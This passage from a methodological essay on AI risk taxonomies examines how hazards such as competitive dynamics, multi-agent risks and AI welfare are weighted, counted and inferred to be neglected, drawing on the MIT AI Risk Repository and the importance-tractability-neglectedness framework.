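The results also depend on where the thresholds are set. In a pilot version of the scale, a financial loss counted as catastrophic from $10 billion. The team raised this to $100 billion because some AI hazards already seemed to cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A loss of $50 billion now fits no level. The team warns that small changes to the definitions could move individual hazards across the 10% chance of catastrophe that it uses as a reference point.

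Researchers can rank some hazards without choosing weights by comparing them separately on each kind of harm. If one hazard is expected to cause more deaths, larger financial losses and more damage to democracy than another, it ranks higher whatever the weights, provided none is negative. This method leaves many pairs unranked. To rank those, researchers need weights, which they can at least state so that readers who would choose different ones can recalculate the ranking.

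### Whose harm counts

Leaving a group out of the calculation gives its losses a weight of zero. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. The list does not include AI systems. Animals could count as part of the environment, but that term usually means species and habitats, and a hazard can make millions of farmed animals suffer without endangering any species.

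Saeri and colleagues faced both problems. None of their ten areas of harm covered animals or AI systems, so they told experts who rated AI welfare to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Experts found that difficult, and several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the hazard is unimportant. They also said the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

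Few people doubt that a pig can suffer, so the dispute is mostly about how much its suffering should count, but it is uncertain whether AI systems can be harmed at all. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain kind of system can suffer could multiply the harm to those systems by 0.01. The result might still be large if companies run millions of copies. Others would object that a guess about machine sentience is too weak to support this calculation, and that multiplying it by a huge number of copies makes a doubtful figure look impressive. Either way, a low score on a scale that doesn't count harm to AI systems is not evidence about the size of that harm.

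Governments can also change which harms official guidance mentions. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to NIST's page for the framework, which has been updated since publication. An organisation that took its list of harms from the revised text could give those hazards less weight, even though their effects had not changed.

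### Causes that act through other hazards

Some hazards do most of their damage by making others worse. Competitive dynamics is one example. A race between developers harms people indirectly, when a rushed system fails, and that failure already belongs in the category of lack of capability or robustness.

Suppose unreliable AI systems would cause 1,000 expected deaths if developers took their time, but cause 1,500 because developers are racing. Competition is therefore responsible for 500 of these deaths. Adding 1,500 deaths under unreliability to 500 under competition gives 2,000, which counts 500 deaths twice. The error grows with more causes. If the extra deaths occur only when developers race and regulators also fail to check their products, ending either problem would prevent all 500. Listing 500 under governance failure as well brings the total to 2,500, although the true figure is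 still 1,500.

Overlapping categories cause the same problem even when one hazard doesn't lead to another. Saeri and colleagues point out that when an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the event plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding the hazards' probabilities also doesn't give the overall chance of a catastrophe. If ten independent hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 65%, but it is only 10% if the ten are descriptions of the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance, and they think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

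The right way to count depends on the purpose. A count of total harm should assign each death to only one hazard, which in this example gives 1,500 deaths to unreliability and none to competition. A decision about where to intervene should use the number of deaths that removing each hazard would prevent, which is 1,500 for unreliability and 500 for competition. Adding these two figures would count some deaths twice. Competitive dynamics, which 14 of the 74 taxonomies list, could therefore be among the most important hazards by the second method and score zero by the first.

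## The argument from "rarely listed" to "neglected"

A reader who sees how few taxonomies list competitive dynamics might conclude that the world pays too little attention to races between AI developers. That may be true, but the count alone doesn't establish it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Few taxonomies list the hazard.
2. The number of taxonomies that list a hazard tracks the effort people spend on it, so this hazard gets little effort.
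3. The hazard is important enough, and tractable enough, to warrant more than a little effort.
4. Therefore, the hazard is neglected.

A hazard is neglected if it receives less effort than its importance and tractability warrant. Effort here includes money, staff time, research and lawmaking, and tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce the harm. Calling a hazard neglected therefore criticizes how people allocate their effort, rather than just describing how little the hazard receives.

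A coverage count can support only premise 1. Premise 2 links lists to budgets, so testing it requires figures on spending, staff and laws. Supporting premise 3 requires an estimate of expected harm and some idea of what extra work would achieve.

The words "more than a little" keep premise 3 from assuming the conclusion. If the premise were that the hazard warrants more effort than it gets now, the conclusion would follow from it alone, because that is what "neglected" means. The argument uses the count only as a rough estimate of current effort, so anyone who has the actual spending figures can drop the first two premises.

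### The argument in print

Few writers set out all the premises. Slattery and colleagues come close when they observe that most frameworks leave out AI welfare and multi-agent risks "despite their potential significance". They argue that multi-agent risks matter because AI systems increasingly act without supervision and interact with one another, and that AI welfare deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. Both reasons support premise 3, and neither depends on how many frameworks list these hazards.

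Their conclusion is also weaker than a claim of neglect. They recommend that new taxonomies cover these hazards instead of repeating well-covered ones such as socioeconomic harm. Adding a line to a checklist takes almost no effort, so even a small chance that a hazard matters justifies adding it. Paying 50 researchers to work on the hazard would need a much stronger case. A hazard can therefore be missing from most taxonomies, and worth adding to them, without being neglected.

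Slattery and colleagues are more careful about timing. Of the risks in the repository, 62% arise after a system goes into use and 13% before. They write that the right split would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not collect, though they worry that too much focus on later risks could hide dangers in development. They don't repeat this caveat for the rare subdomains, but it applies there too. Elsewhere they suggest that the database could guide research priorities, citing their finding that human-caused risks before deployment "receive minimal attention". Here they use a share of entries as a measure of attention, which assumes premise 2.

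Neil Thompson's remark about overlooking risks "of similar importance" does not depend on this assumption. *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, an ITPro news article about the first version of the repository, includes his preceding sentence, in which he says the team plans to look for shortcomings in how organisations respond. He was therefore talking about measuring responses directly rather than inferring them from lists. The phrase "of similar importance" states premise 3 as a condition, and Thompson did not claim that any hazard had met it. The next steps ITPro describes follow the same logic, with experts rating the risks and the team then comparing the ratings with AI developers' public documents. The article's opening is less careful, reporting that most frameworks miss "key risks" although nobody had yet ranked the risks in the database.

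Peter Slattery made a different argument in the interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. He said people who consult one or two sources may think they have the full picture and so could "overlook crucial threats". This argument is about what readers know, so it doesn't need premise 2. The counts are good evidence that one or two sources give an incomplete picture, since two taxonomies picked at random from the current repository would together cover only about 13 of the 24 subdomains on average. Whether the other 11 include any crucial threats still depends on how important those subdomains are.

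### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The best-known method for deciding whether a problem deserves more effort comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that donors look for causes where the world could be much better than it is and where there are few other strong funders. By 2014, in GiveWell's *Potential U.S. policy focus areas*, the criteria had become importance, tractability and crowdedness. The GiveWell project behind this work grew into Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose *Strategic Cause Selection* keeps importance and tractability but replaces crowdedness with "neglectedness".

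The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned the criteria into a formula, which it explains in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The aim is to estimate how much good an extra dollar, or an extra worker, would do. The formula splits this into three factors:

- **Scale** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Solvability** (tractability) = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
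- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves good done per extra dollar. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs its victims $10 billion a year, the world spends $100 million a year fighting it, and spending 10% more would cut the losses by 0.5%. Each 1% of the losses is $100 million, each 1% increase in spending prevents 0.05% of the losses, and an extra dollar increases spending by 0.000001%. The product is $5 of losses prevented per extra dollar. A direct calculation gives the same result, since 10% more spending is $10 million and would prevent $50 million in losses.

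Neglectedness in this formula is one divided by current effort, expressed as a percentage. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending against factory farming at under $100 million and spending on global health at about $300 billion. An extra million dollars would therefore increase the first by more than 1% and the second by about 0.0003%.

This differs from the word's ordinary meaning. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, a talk that presents the same formula using calculus, prefers "uncrowdedness" because some people use "neglectedness" to mean that an area ought to get more resources. A problem can score very high on neglectedness in the formula and still deserve no more effort. Cotton-Barratt gives two examples. Helping a single bee would be easy and nobody else is doing it, but the benefit would be tiny. A perpetual motion machine would be wonderful and hardly anyone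 is working on one, but no amount of work would produce it. Both problems get little effort, but premise 3 of the argument from rarity is false of both.

The factors also vary over very different ranges. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, scale varies by a factor of 100 million, neglectedness by a million and solvability, or tractability, by 10,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the framework, argues that tractability really varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. Even if document counts tracked effort exactly, the roughly 22-fold gap between unfair discrimination and AI welfare could easily be smaller than the gap in importance. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale because they differ so widely, and it treats an overall difference of up to three points, or about 30-fold, as a close call.

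### When low effort makes extra effort more valuable

The usual reason for preferring problems that get little effort is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later contributors get worse ones. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a goldfield, where the first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and those after them need heavy machinery. Cotton-Barratt also says mass vaccination was once probably the best buy in global health, until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it and left other donors with less cost-effective options.

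If returns don't diminish, however, the preference has no basis. Suppose two hazards are equally bad and equally hard to reduce, but people spend $1 million a year on hazard A and $100 million on hazard B. The value of an extra dollar depends on how progress grows with total effort, *R*:

| Returns to effort | Progress is proportional to | Value of an extra dollar on A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
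| Diminishing quickly | log *R* | 100 times as much |
| Diminishing slowly | √*R* | 10 times as much |
| Constant | *R* | The same |
| Increasing | *R*² | One hundredth as much |

In every row, A scores 100 times as high as B on the formula's measure of neglectedness. When returns are constant, A's solvability is 100 times lower because a 1% increase in a small budget produces very little progress, and the two differences cancel exactly. Low effort therefore raises the value of extra effort only in the first two rows, where returns diminish.

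80,000 Hours thinks returns normally diminish, most likely along a logarithmic curve. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to scale times tractability, divided by current spending. Coefficient Giving reports that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money ($80 billion a year against $800 million). If doubling the research budget would prevent the same fraction of deaths from either disease, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research would save about 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 times as many lives as an extra dollar for cancer research.

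The same curve gives a more precise definition of "neglected". A fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each hazard achieves the same amount. With logarithmic returns, that happens when spending on each hazard is proportional to its scale times its tractability. For example, hazard A might get $1 million and hazard B $100 million. If scale times tractability is 100 times larger for B, this division is right and A is not neglected. If the products are equal, each hazard should get $50.5 million and A is badly neglected. Spending alone therefore doesn't show whether a hazard is neglected, and neither does a count used as a proxy for spending.

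Cotton-Barratt separates two meanings of "priority" that this example could confuse: how much the world should spend on a problem in total, and how much good the next dollar would do. Climate change could rank near the top for the total spending it deserves but much lower for the value of the next dollar, because so many people already work on it. Calling a hazard neglected is a claim about the next dollar, so a neglected hazard may still deserve only a small budget.

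### Objections to the framework

Critics have mostly attacked the neglectedness factor, which is the one that a coverage count might inform.

Other people may have good reasons for leaving a problem alone. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes work on its causes. 80,000 Hours points out that this is partly because many scientists think ageing would be very hard to prevent. At the extreme, well-informed funders with the same values would move money until no problem they funded offered a better return than any other. A small budget would then not indicate an opportunity, and a budget of zero would suggest that the problem offered a worse return than the ones they funded. 80,000 Hours accepts that low effort is a good guide only when others neglect the area for bad reasons. But it argues that society is far from efficient at doing good and gives too little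 weight to some groups, such as future generations.

That reply fits AI welfare fairly well. AI systems cannot vote, sue or pay for research, so if some of them can suffer, there is no reason to expect the effort on their behalf to match the harm. The reply fits competitive dynamics less well, because governments and companies have their own strong reasons to care about a dangerous race. If they do little about it, the cause may be that no developer can stop racing alone, which would be a problem of tractability.

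A second group of objections is that returns don't always diminish. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the 80,000 Hours framework, describes problems that pay off only at the end, such as eliminating an infectious disease or developing a vaccine. If the work takes a fixed number of hours and is useless until it is finished, the thousandth hour contributes as much as the first, however many people have already contributed. The essay adds that returns can also rise, for example when early research shows later workers where the easy gains are. It concludes that people should check empirically whether returns diminish in each field.

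*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) replies that the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) formula is only the chain rule from calculus. It holds for any curve, including one that rises slowly during a set-up period and flattens later. This is correct, but the step from "few people work on this" to "more people should" still needs a particular kind of curve. 80,000 Hours uses expected values for all-or-nothing problems, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. This scores such problems fairly, but someone still has to estimate how much an extra worker raises the chance.

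*Against neglectedness* also finds fault with the algebra. If nobody works on a problem, any effort at all is an infinite percentage increase, so solvability is undefined for the least crowded problems. In practice, 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The essay also objects that the percentages cancel, which makes the formula a roundabout way of writing "good done per dollar". They do cancel, and anyone with a direct estimate of what a dollar would do should use it, but people without one can often still estimate the size of a problem and the money spent on it.

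Loose versions of the framework can count the same fact three times. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* points out that a cause can remain important because nobody has dealt with it, and tractable because nobody has tried the easy solutions. Someone who scores the three criteria by impression may therefore rate a cause highly on all of them just because it is neglected. A reader of the repository could do this with multi-agent risks by reasoning that, because few taxonomies list them, the problem must still be large and the first steps easy. Premise 3 would then rest on premise 1, and the argument would have no independent evidence of importance or tractability.

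The last difficulty is deciding what counts as work on a problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay about errors in rough estimates, warns against measuring importance for a broad problem and effort for a narrow one. Its example is improving how institutions make decisions. The benefits would be enormous and few people describe their job that way, but a great many work on making institutions more sensible. A subdomain's title can cause the same mistake if only work that uses the title is counted. An economist who studies how pricing software learns to keep prices high is working on collusion between AI systems, even if they have never heard the term "multi-agent risks".

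GiveWell ran into this problem with migration. It found little discussion of migration as a way to reduce poverty, and no other philanthropic funder focused on it for that reason. But US immigration policy as a whole was crowded and bitterly contested, and GiveWell left open whether the cause was crowded. A crowded problem can also contain a promising solution that hardly anyone is working on, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues.

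Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving, whose predecessor devised the criteria, has given more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict. It also funds work in crowded areas if they matter enough. An argument that starts from low effort therefore relies on a factor that even the framework's originators don't require.

### The opposite inference

Some readers draw the opposite conclusion from a low count. If dozens of specialists have each drawn up a list of AI's risks and almost none of them included a hazard, perhaps it doesn't matter much. This treats every taxonomy as expert testimony:

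1. Few taxonomies list the hazard.
2. The authors are competent to judge which hazards are important.
3. They reached their judgements independently.
4. They chose what to list by importance.
5. Therefore, the hazard is probably unimportant.

The reasoning is reasonable when all the premises hold. Suppose each author lists an important hazard 60% of the time and an unimportant one 20% of the time. An unimportant hazard is twice as likely to be left out (80% against 40%), so one omission doubles the odds that the hazard is unimportant. Ten independent omissions multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

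That calculation depends on each of the assumptions about the authors. If ten authors copied their lists from the same source, their omissions count as one, and the odds only double. If the authors can't tell important hazards from unimportant ones, they leave out both at the same rate, and an omission doesn't change the odds. The same is true if they can tell but choose by some other rule, such as what a company can fix or what today's chatbots do.

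The calculation gives an absurd answer with the real counts, which are five documents that list multi-agent risks and 69 that don't. Each listing triples the odds that the hazard is important (60% against 20%), and each omission halves them (40% against 80%). Together, the 74 documents multiply the odds that it is unimportant by 2⁶⁹ ÷ 3⁵, which is more than two billion billion, and nobody should be that sure of anything about AI. Borrowing between authors would explain part of the error, and their choice of subject would explain more. Slattery and colleagues note that most frameworks focus on language models and not on emerging concerns such as systems of many agents. Someone classifying the harms of a single chatbot has no reason to mention conflict between AI systems, so leaving it out doesn't mean they judged it unimportant.

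If at least some authors choose hazards partly by importance, a low count is still weak evidence of low importance. The better the lists track importance, the less likely a rarely listed hazard is to warrant much effort. Anyone who argues from a low count to neglect must therefore think the authors misjudged the hazard or weren't choosing by importance, and should be able to explain why.

### Four test cases

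We can test the two inferences on hazards whose importance and funding we stipulate. The table assumes that extra effort would help with every hazard except the trivial one, where there is almost nothing to gain.

| Hazard | "Rarely listed, so neglected" | "Rarely listed, so unimportant" |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial, and nobody lists it | Wrong | Right |
| Grave and unfunded, and nobody lists it | Right | Wrong |
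| Grave and well staffed, but rarely listed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Grave and unfunded, but listed everywhere | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

One example of a trivial hazard is a music app recommending the same song twice in an afternoon. No taxonomy lists it, and presumably nobody is funded to study it, so the first two premises of the argument from neglect are true. Premise 3 is false because the harm is too small to warrant any effort beyond what the app's developers would make anyway. The opposite inference gets this case right, as would any rule that dismissed every unlisted hazard.

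Naming a grave AI hazard that no one lists would put it on a list, so the example here comes from another field, where a serious problem went almost unfunded. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year, according to Coefficient Giving, yet before 2024 it attracted only about $10–15 million a year from philanthropists. Malaria and tuberculosis, with similar health burdens, attracted around 100 times as much. The problem was also tractable. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, lead levels in people's blood fell by about 30%. Coefficient Giving based its case on deaths, funding and a measured effect, without needing to count how many lists of health risks mention lead. A grave AI hazard that no one lists would have a count of zero, the same as the repeated song, so no rule based only on the count could judge both correctly.

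Errors in software that reads medical scans could be a hazard of the third kind. Manufacturers, hospitals and medical regulators all have staff whose job is to catch them, but a general taxonomy may have no separate entry for them. It would be a mistake to infer from the missing entry that the errors are neglected, since those staff don't need a general taxonomy to do their work, or that the errors are unimportant, since a missed tumour can kill. In this case premise 2 of the argument from neglect is false, and so is the assumption that authors list hazards by importance.

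Neither inference applies to a hazard that every taxonomy lists, because both start from a low count. But a reader may wrongly reverse the argument from neglect and assume that a hazard on every list is being adequately addressed. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that a problem can get a lot of discussion without much investment. If seventy-four authors each wrote a paragraph about a hazard and never returned to it, its document share would be 100% even though nobody was working on it.

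## Why a hazard may be rarely listed

Authors may leave a hazard out of a taxonomy for at least six reasons, and what a low count means depends on the reason. A low count is a fair guide to a hazard's importance if authors left it out because it is trivial, but it is almost no evidence either way if they copied a list that didn't include it.

Each reason predicts a pattern that a reader can look for in the grid of 74 documents and 24 subdomains that Slattery and colleagues published:

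| Why authors omit the hazard | Pattern to expect in the grid |
|---|---|
| They think it is mild or unlikely | It appears mainly in long lists, which have room for lesser hazards |
| It is irrelevant to the list's purpose | It is missing from lists with one purpose and present in others |
| It is new | Its share rises with the year of publication |
| Nobody could fix it, or nobody has the job | Companies list it less often than governments and charities do |
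| The people who worry about it don't write taxonomies | Its share differs by the authors' field, country or employer |
| They copied from well-known lists | Lists closely match the earlier lists they draw on |

Several reasons can apply to the same hazard. Multi-agent risks have only five crosses in the grid and AI welfare has two, too few to show a clear pattern on most of these tests. Competitive dynamics, with 14 crosses, is a useful comparison.

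### Authors may think it is minor

The grid contains no severity ratings, but the length of a list gives a clue to how important its author considered the hazards on it. A short list presumably contains the hazards its author thought important, while a long one has room for lesser ones. A hazard that authors consider minor should therefore appear almost entirely in long lists.

Of the 72 documents with any crosses, 30 cover six subdomains or fewer and 42 cover seven or more.

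| Subdomain | Short lists (of 30) | Long lists (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 | 5.4 (18%) | 19.9 (47%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 (17%) | 9 (21%) |
| Pollution of information ecosystem | 1 (3%) | 11 (26%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0 | 12 (29%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 1 (3%) | 4 (10%) |
| AI welfare | 0 | 2 (5%) |

Competitive dynamics appears unusually often in short lists. Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy of risks to whole societies covers only four subdomains, and competition is one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview of catastrophic risks covers six and also includes it. Competition evidently wasn't added to either list to fill space. Unequal performance across groups shows the opposite pattern. All 12 taxonomies that include it are long, so it may be mentioned only when authors divide discrimination into fine categories.

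Neither pattern is strong. Short lists contain 21% of the crosses in the grid. At that rate, competitive dynamics would have three crosses in short lists, and it has five. Unequal performance would have two or three, and it has none, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The test provides almost no evidence about multi-agent risks or AI welfare. The only short list that mentions multi-agent risks comes from Hammond and colleagues' report, which is devoted to that topic.

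The test also measures only what authors thought, and they could be wrong. Judging whether these hazards really are mild or unlikely requires severity ratings and incident data.

### The list may have another purpose

A list can omit a serious hazard for a good reason. A company checking a chatbot before release needs to know whether the chatbot produces hate speech or leaks personal data. An arms race between states might be far more dangerous, but the person running the checks can't test for it or fix it.

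Eleven of the 74 documents have titles that mention evaluation, assessment or benchmarks. Most of them concern tests for language models, such as SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions from Tsinghua University. They have very different contents from the rest:

| Subdomain | Documents about testing (of 11) | Other documents (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 10 | 14 |
| Governance failure | 0 | 20 |
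| Competitive dynamics | 0 | 14 |

Toxic content appears in 91% of the testing documents and 22% of the others, because testers can ask a chatbot for hate speech and score the answer. They cannot find out whether a developer rushed a release by questioning its chatbot. Twenty-six documents list governance failure, competitive dynamics or both, and none of them is among the 11 testing documents. If the 26 were scattered at random, the chance of this would be about 0.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after the grid had been examined, but the pattern is what the purpose explanation predicts.

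Differences in the documents' purposes probably explain part of the low count for competitive dynamics. Leaving out the 11 testing documents raises its share from 19% to 22%, which is still well below average. None of the 11 lists multi-agent risks or AI welfare either, but this is weak evidence. Only five documents list multi-agent risks, and there is a 44% probability that none of the five would be a testing document by chance alone.

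### The hazard may be new

Slattery and colleagues describe AI welfare and multi-agent risks as emerging areas that taxonomies have not yet incorporated. If so, recent documents should list them more often than older ones.

| Year of publication | Documents | Multi-agent risks | AI welfare | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
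| 2024 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The rise in multi-agent risks by publication year may partly reflect when the MIT AI Risk Repository's team added that subdomain. None of the 42 documents published by 2023 is marked as covering it, compared with 10% of those from 2024 and 27% of those from 2025. But the team added the subdomain only in 2025. According to the repository's version history, none of the 56 documents that entered in 2024 is marked as covering multi-agent risks, compared with five of the 18 that entered in 2025.

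Documents published in 2024 help to separate the two effects, because some entered the database before the change and some after:

| | Entered in 2024 | Entered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by 2023 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 1 |
| Published in 2024 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 6 |
| Published in 2025 | – | 3 of 11 |

Among documents from the same year, only those that the team read after creating the subdomain have a cross. If the date of entry made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance of both 2024 crosses falling in the later group. Among the documents that entered in 2025, the share with a cross does not rise with publication year. It is 33% for those published in 2024 and 27% for those published in 2025. The apparent growth in the first table could therefore come entirely from the addition of the subdomain. The grid doesn't show that authors became more interested in the subject as AI agents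 came into use, though they may well have.

This also makes multi-agent risks look less rare. Five of 18 taxonomies (28%) mention them, about the same share as for governance failure, compared with the published figure of 7%. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 12% to 51%, and without Hammond and colleagues' report the count would be four of 17 (24%). Both 28% and 24% are better estimates than 7% of how often current taxonomies mention the hazard.

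AI welfare gives a cleaner test of the novelty explanation because it had its own subdomain from the first version. The two documents that list it are Meek and colleagues' 2016 literature review, which is one of the two oldest in the collection, and a document from 2025. None of the 61 documents published between 2017 and 2024 mentions it. Since the idea appeared so early, novelty does not explain why it is rarely listed. The hazard could still have become more pressing as systems grew more capable, but if so, most authors had not responded by 2025.

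Competitive dynamics shows no upward trend either. Its share was 33% in 2022 and between 15% and 24% in each year since.

### Nobody may have the job of fixing it

Authors often write taxonomies for people who will act on them, so they may leave out hazards that their readers can do little about. A company can filter its chatbot's output, but it can't stop a race between companies by itself. If this affects which hazards are listed, authors at companies would list competitive dynamics less often than authors at governments, charities and universities.

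Industry authors list the hazard less often. Only one of the 15 documents whose corresponding author works in industry includes it, compared with 13 of the other 59 (22%). The exception is a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues at Virtue AI, a security company, who drew their categories from government regulations as well as company policies. But with so few documents, one or none of the 15 would include the hazard about one time in six by chance, even if industry authors were no less likely to list it.

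Governance failure doesn't fit the explanation. No company can fix a country's laws, yet four of the 15 industry documents list this subdomain, as do 16 of the other 59, or 27% of each group. Companies also don't seem to avoid hazards that reflect badly on them. Seven of the 15 industry documents list power centralization, a higher share than in the whole collection, although five of those seven come from Google or Google DeepMind.

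A second check uses the causes that Slattery and colleagues recorded for each entry. They assigned responsibility to humans, to AI systems, or to "other", which covers interactions between the two and entries with no clearly stated cause. Subdomains with many "other" entries are those where nobody in particular is to blame, so they should appear in fewer documents. They tend to, but only slightly. The rank correlation across the 24 subdomains is about −0.2, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exactly opposite and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

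It is more obvious who is responsible for AI welfare than for most hazards, because the company that trains and runs a system decides how to treat it. If authors leave AI welfare out for practical reasons, it is more likely because nobody knows what to do about it than because nobody is responsible for it. They may also leave it out because they doubt the hazard exists, and the grid can't show which reason applies. Expert estimates of what mitigation could achieve measure tractability more directly.

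### The people who worry about it may not write taxonomies

A hazard can also be rarely listed because of who wrote the lists. Two main communities research the harms of AI. AI ethics researchers study the effects of systems already in use, such as biased decisions and exploited workers. AI safety researchers study how to make capable systems reliable and keep them under human control. If one community writes most of the taxonomies, the other's concerns will rarely appear in them, however serious those concerns are.

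Several recent studies have measured how separate the AI ethics and AI safety communities are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's arguments and combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

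The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures don't measure independent agreement. A paper can also leave out the other field because it solves a narrow technical problem.

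The comparison of topics in safety and ethics papers is directly relevant to the rare subdomains. Collusion between AI agents, one form of multi-agent risk, came up mostly in safety papers. Ethics papers discussed working conditions and the environment much more than safety papers did. Both fields discussed weak governance and systems that nobody can interpret.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 AI safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their network included only researchers with at least two of these papers, and 83.1% of its co-authorships were within one field. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

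Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the network's structure and has little to do with the divide. The fields also overlap under Roytburg and Miller's own classification, because 51% of the authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both. And a co-authorship network would miss researchers reading and citing people they never write with.

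The grid doesn't record an author's field, but one subdomain can serve as a rough marker. AI systems that pursue their own goals are a central worry of AI safety, and 35 documents list them. Those 35 can be compared with the other 37 that have any crosses:

| Subdomain | Lists AI pursuing its own goals (of 35) | Doesn't list it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 20 (57%) | 25 (68%) |
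| Competitive dynamics | 11 (31%) | 3 (8%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 4 (11%) | 1 (3%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (6%) | 0 |

Competitive dynamics is listed about four times as often in documents with a safety outlook as in the others. Of the 14 documents that list it, 11 are in the safety group, and chance would put that many or more there only about 1% of the time. Documents in the safety group also list more subdomains, 9.6 on average against 7.3, but that difference is too small to explain a fourfold gap. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are also listed mostly in safety documents, and the only exception is Hammond and colleagues' single-topic report. The counts for all three hazards therefore probably depend on how many safety researchers write taxonomies.

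AI risk taxonomies don't reflect the current balance of research. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a count of papers at AI conferences, safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics at 6.0%. Yet the share of taxonomies that list AI systems pursuing their own goals fell from 69% of those published before 2023 (11 of 16) to 41% of those published since (24 of 58). One likely reason is that many people who had never worked on AI safety began writing about chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

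There is less evidence that an author's country affects which hazards are listed. None of the 22 documents with a corresponding author in the United States lists multi-agent risks, but that would happen by chance about one time in six. A larger problem is that no corresponding author is in Africa and only one is in Latin America, in Brazil. The grid can't be used to work out which hazards the missing authors would have added.

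### Authors may have copied

People who write a new taxonomy usually read the existing ones first. If they borrow the headings, they also inherit the gaps.

A few papers are well placed to influence later lists. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper on language models was the most cited taxonomy in the repository in November 2025, with 1,106 citations. Their 2022 version had 668 and their 2023 paper had 139. Together the three accounted for 31% of the citations to the 20 most cited taxonomies. Authors have probably seen the lists they cite, but a citation doesn't prove copying, since an author may cite a paper only to disagree with it.

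The repository counts these three papers as separate documents, although they are largely the same list. Each therefore adds a cross to the same 13 subdomains. Four other teams also appear twice, and their lists resemble each other much more than lists usually do:

| Documents by the same team | Subdomains treated alike (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 and 2022 | 24 |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 and either earlier paper | 22 |
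| International AI safety report, 2024 and 2025 editions | 22 |
| MLCommons safety benchmark, 2024 and 2025 versions | 20 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | 18 |
| Wirtz and colleagues, 2020 and 2022 | 17 |
| Average pair in the whole collection | 14 |

"Treated alike" means that both documents list the subdomain or both omit it. Counting each of these five teams once would reduce the collection from 74 lists to 68. None of the five teams lists either of the rare hazards, multi-agent risks and AI welfare, so their shares would rise only slightly, from 6.8% to 7.4% and from 2.7% to 2.9% respectively.

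Copying between teams is harder to detect, because the grid doesn't record who cited whom. One indirect test is to compare documents from before and after Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper. If later authors borrowed from it, the 13 subdomains it covers should have become more common, and the other 11 should not have.

| | Six earlier documents | 63 later documents by other authors |
|---|---|---|
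| Average share of the 13 subdomains in Weidinger's list | 26% | 40% |
| Average share of the other 11 | 36% | 28% |

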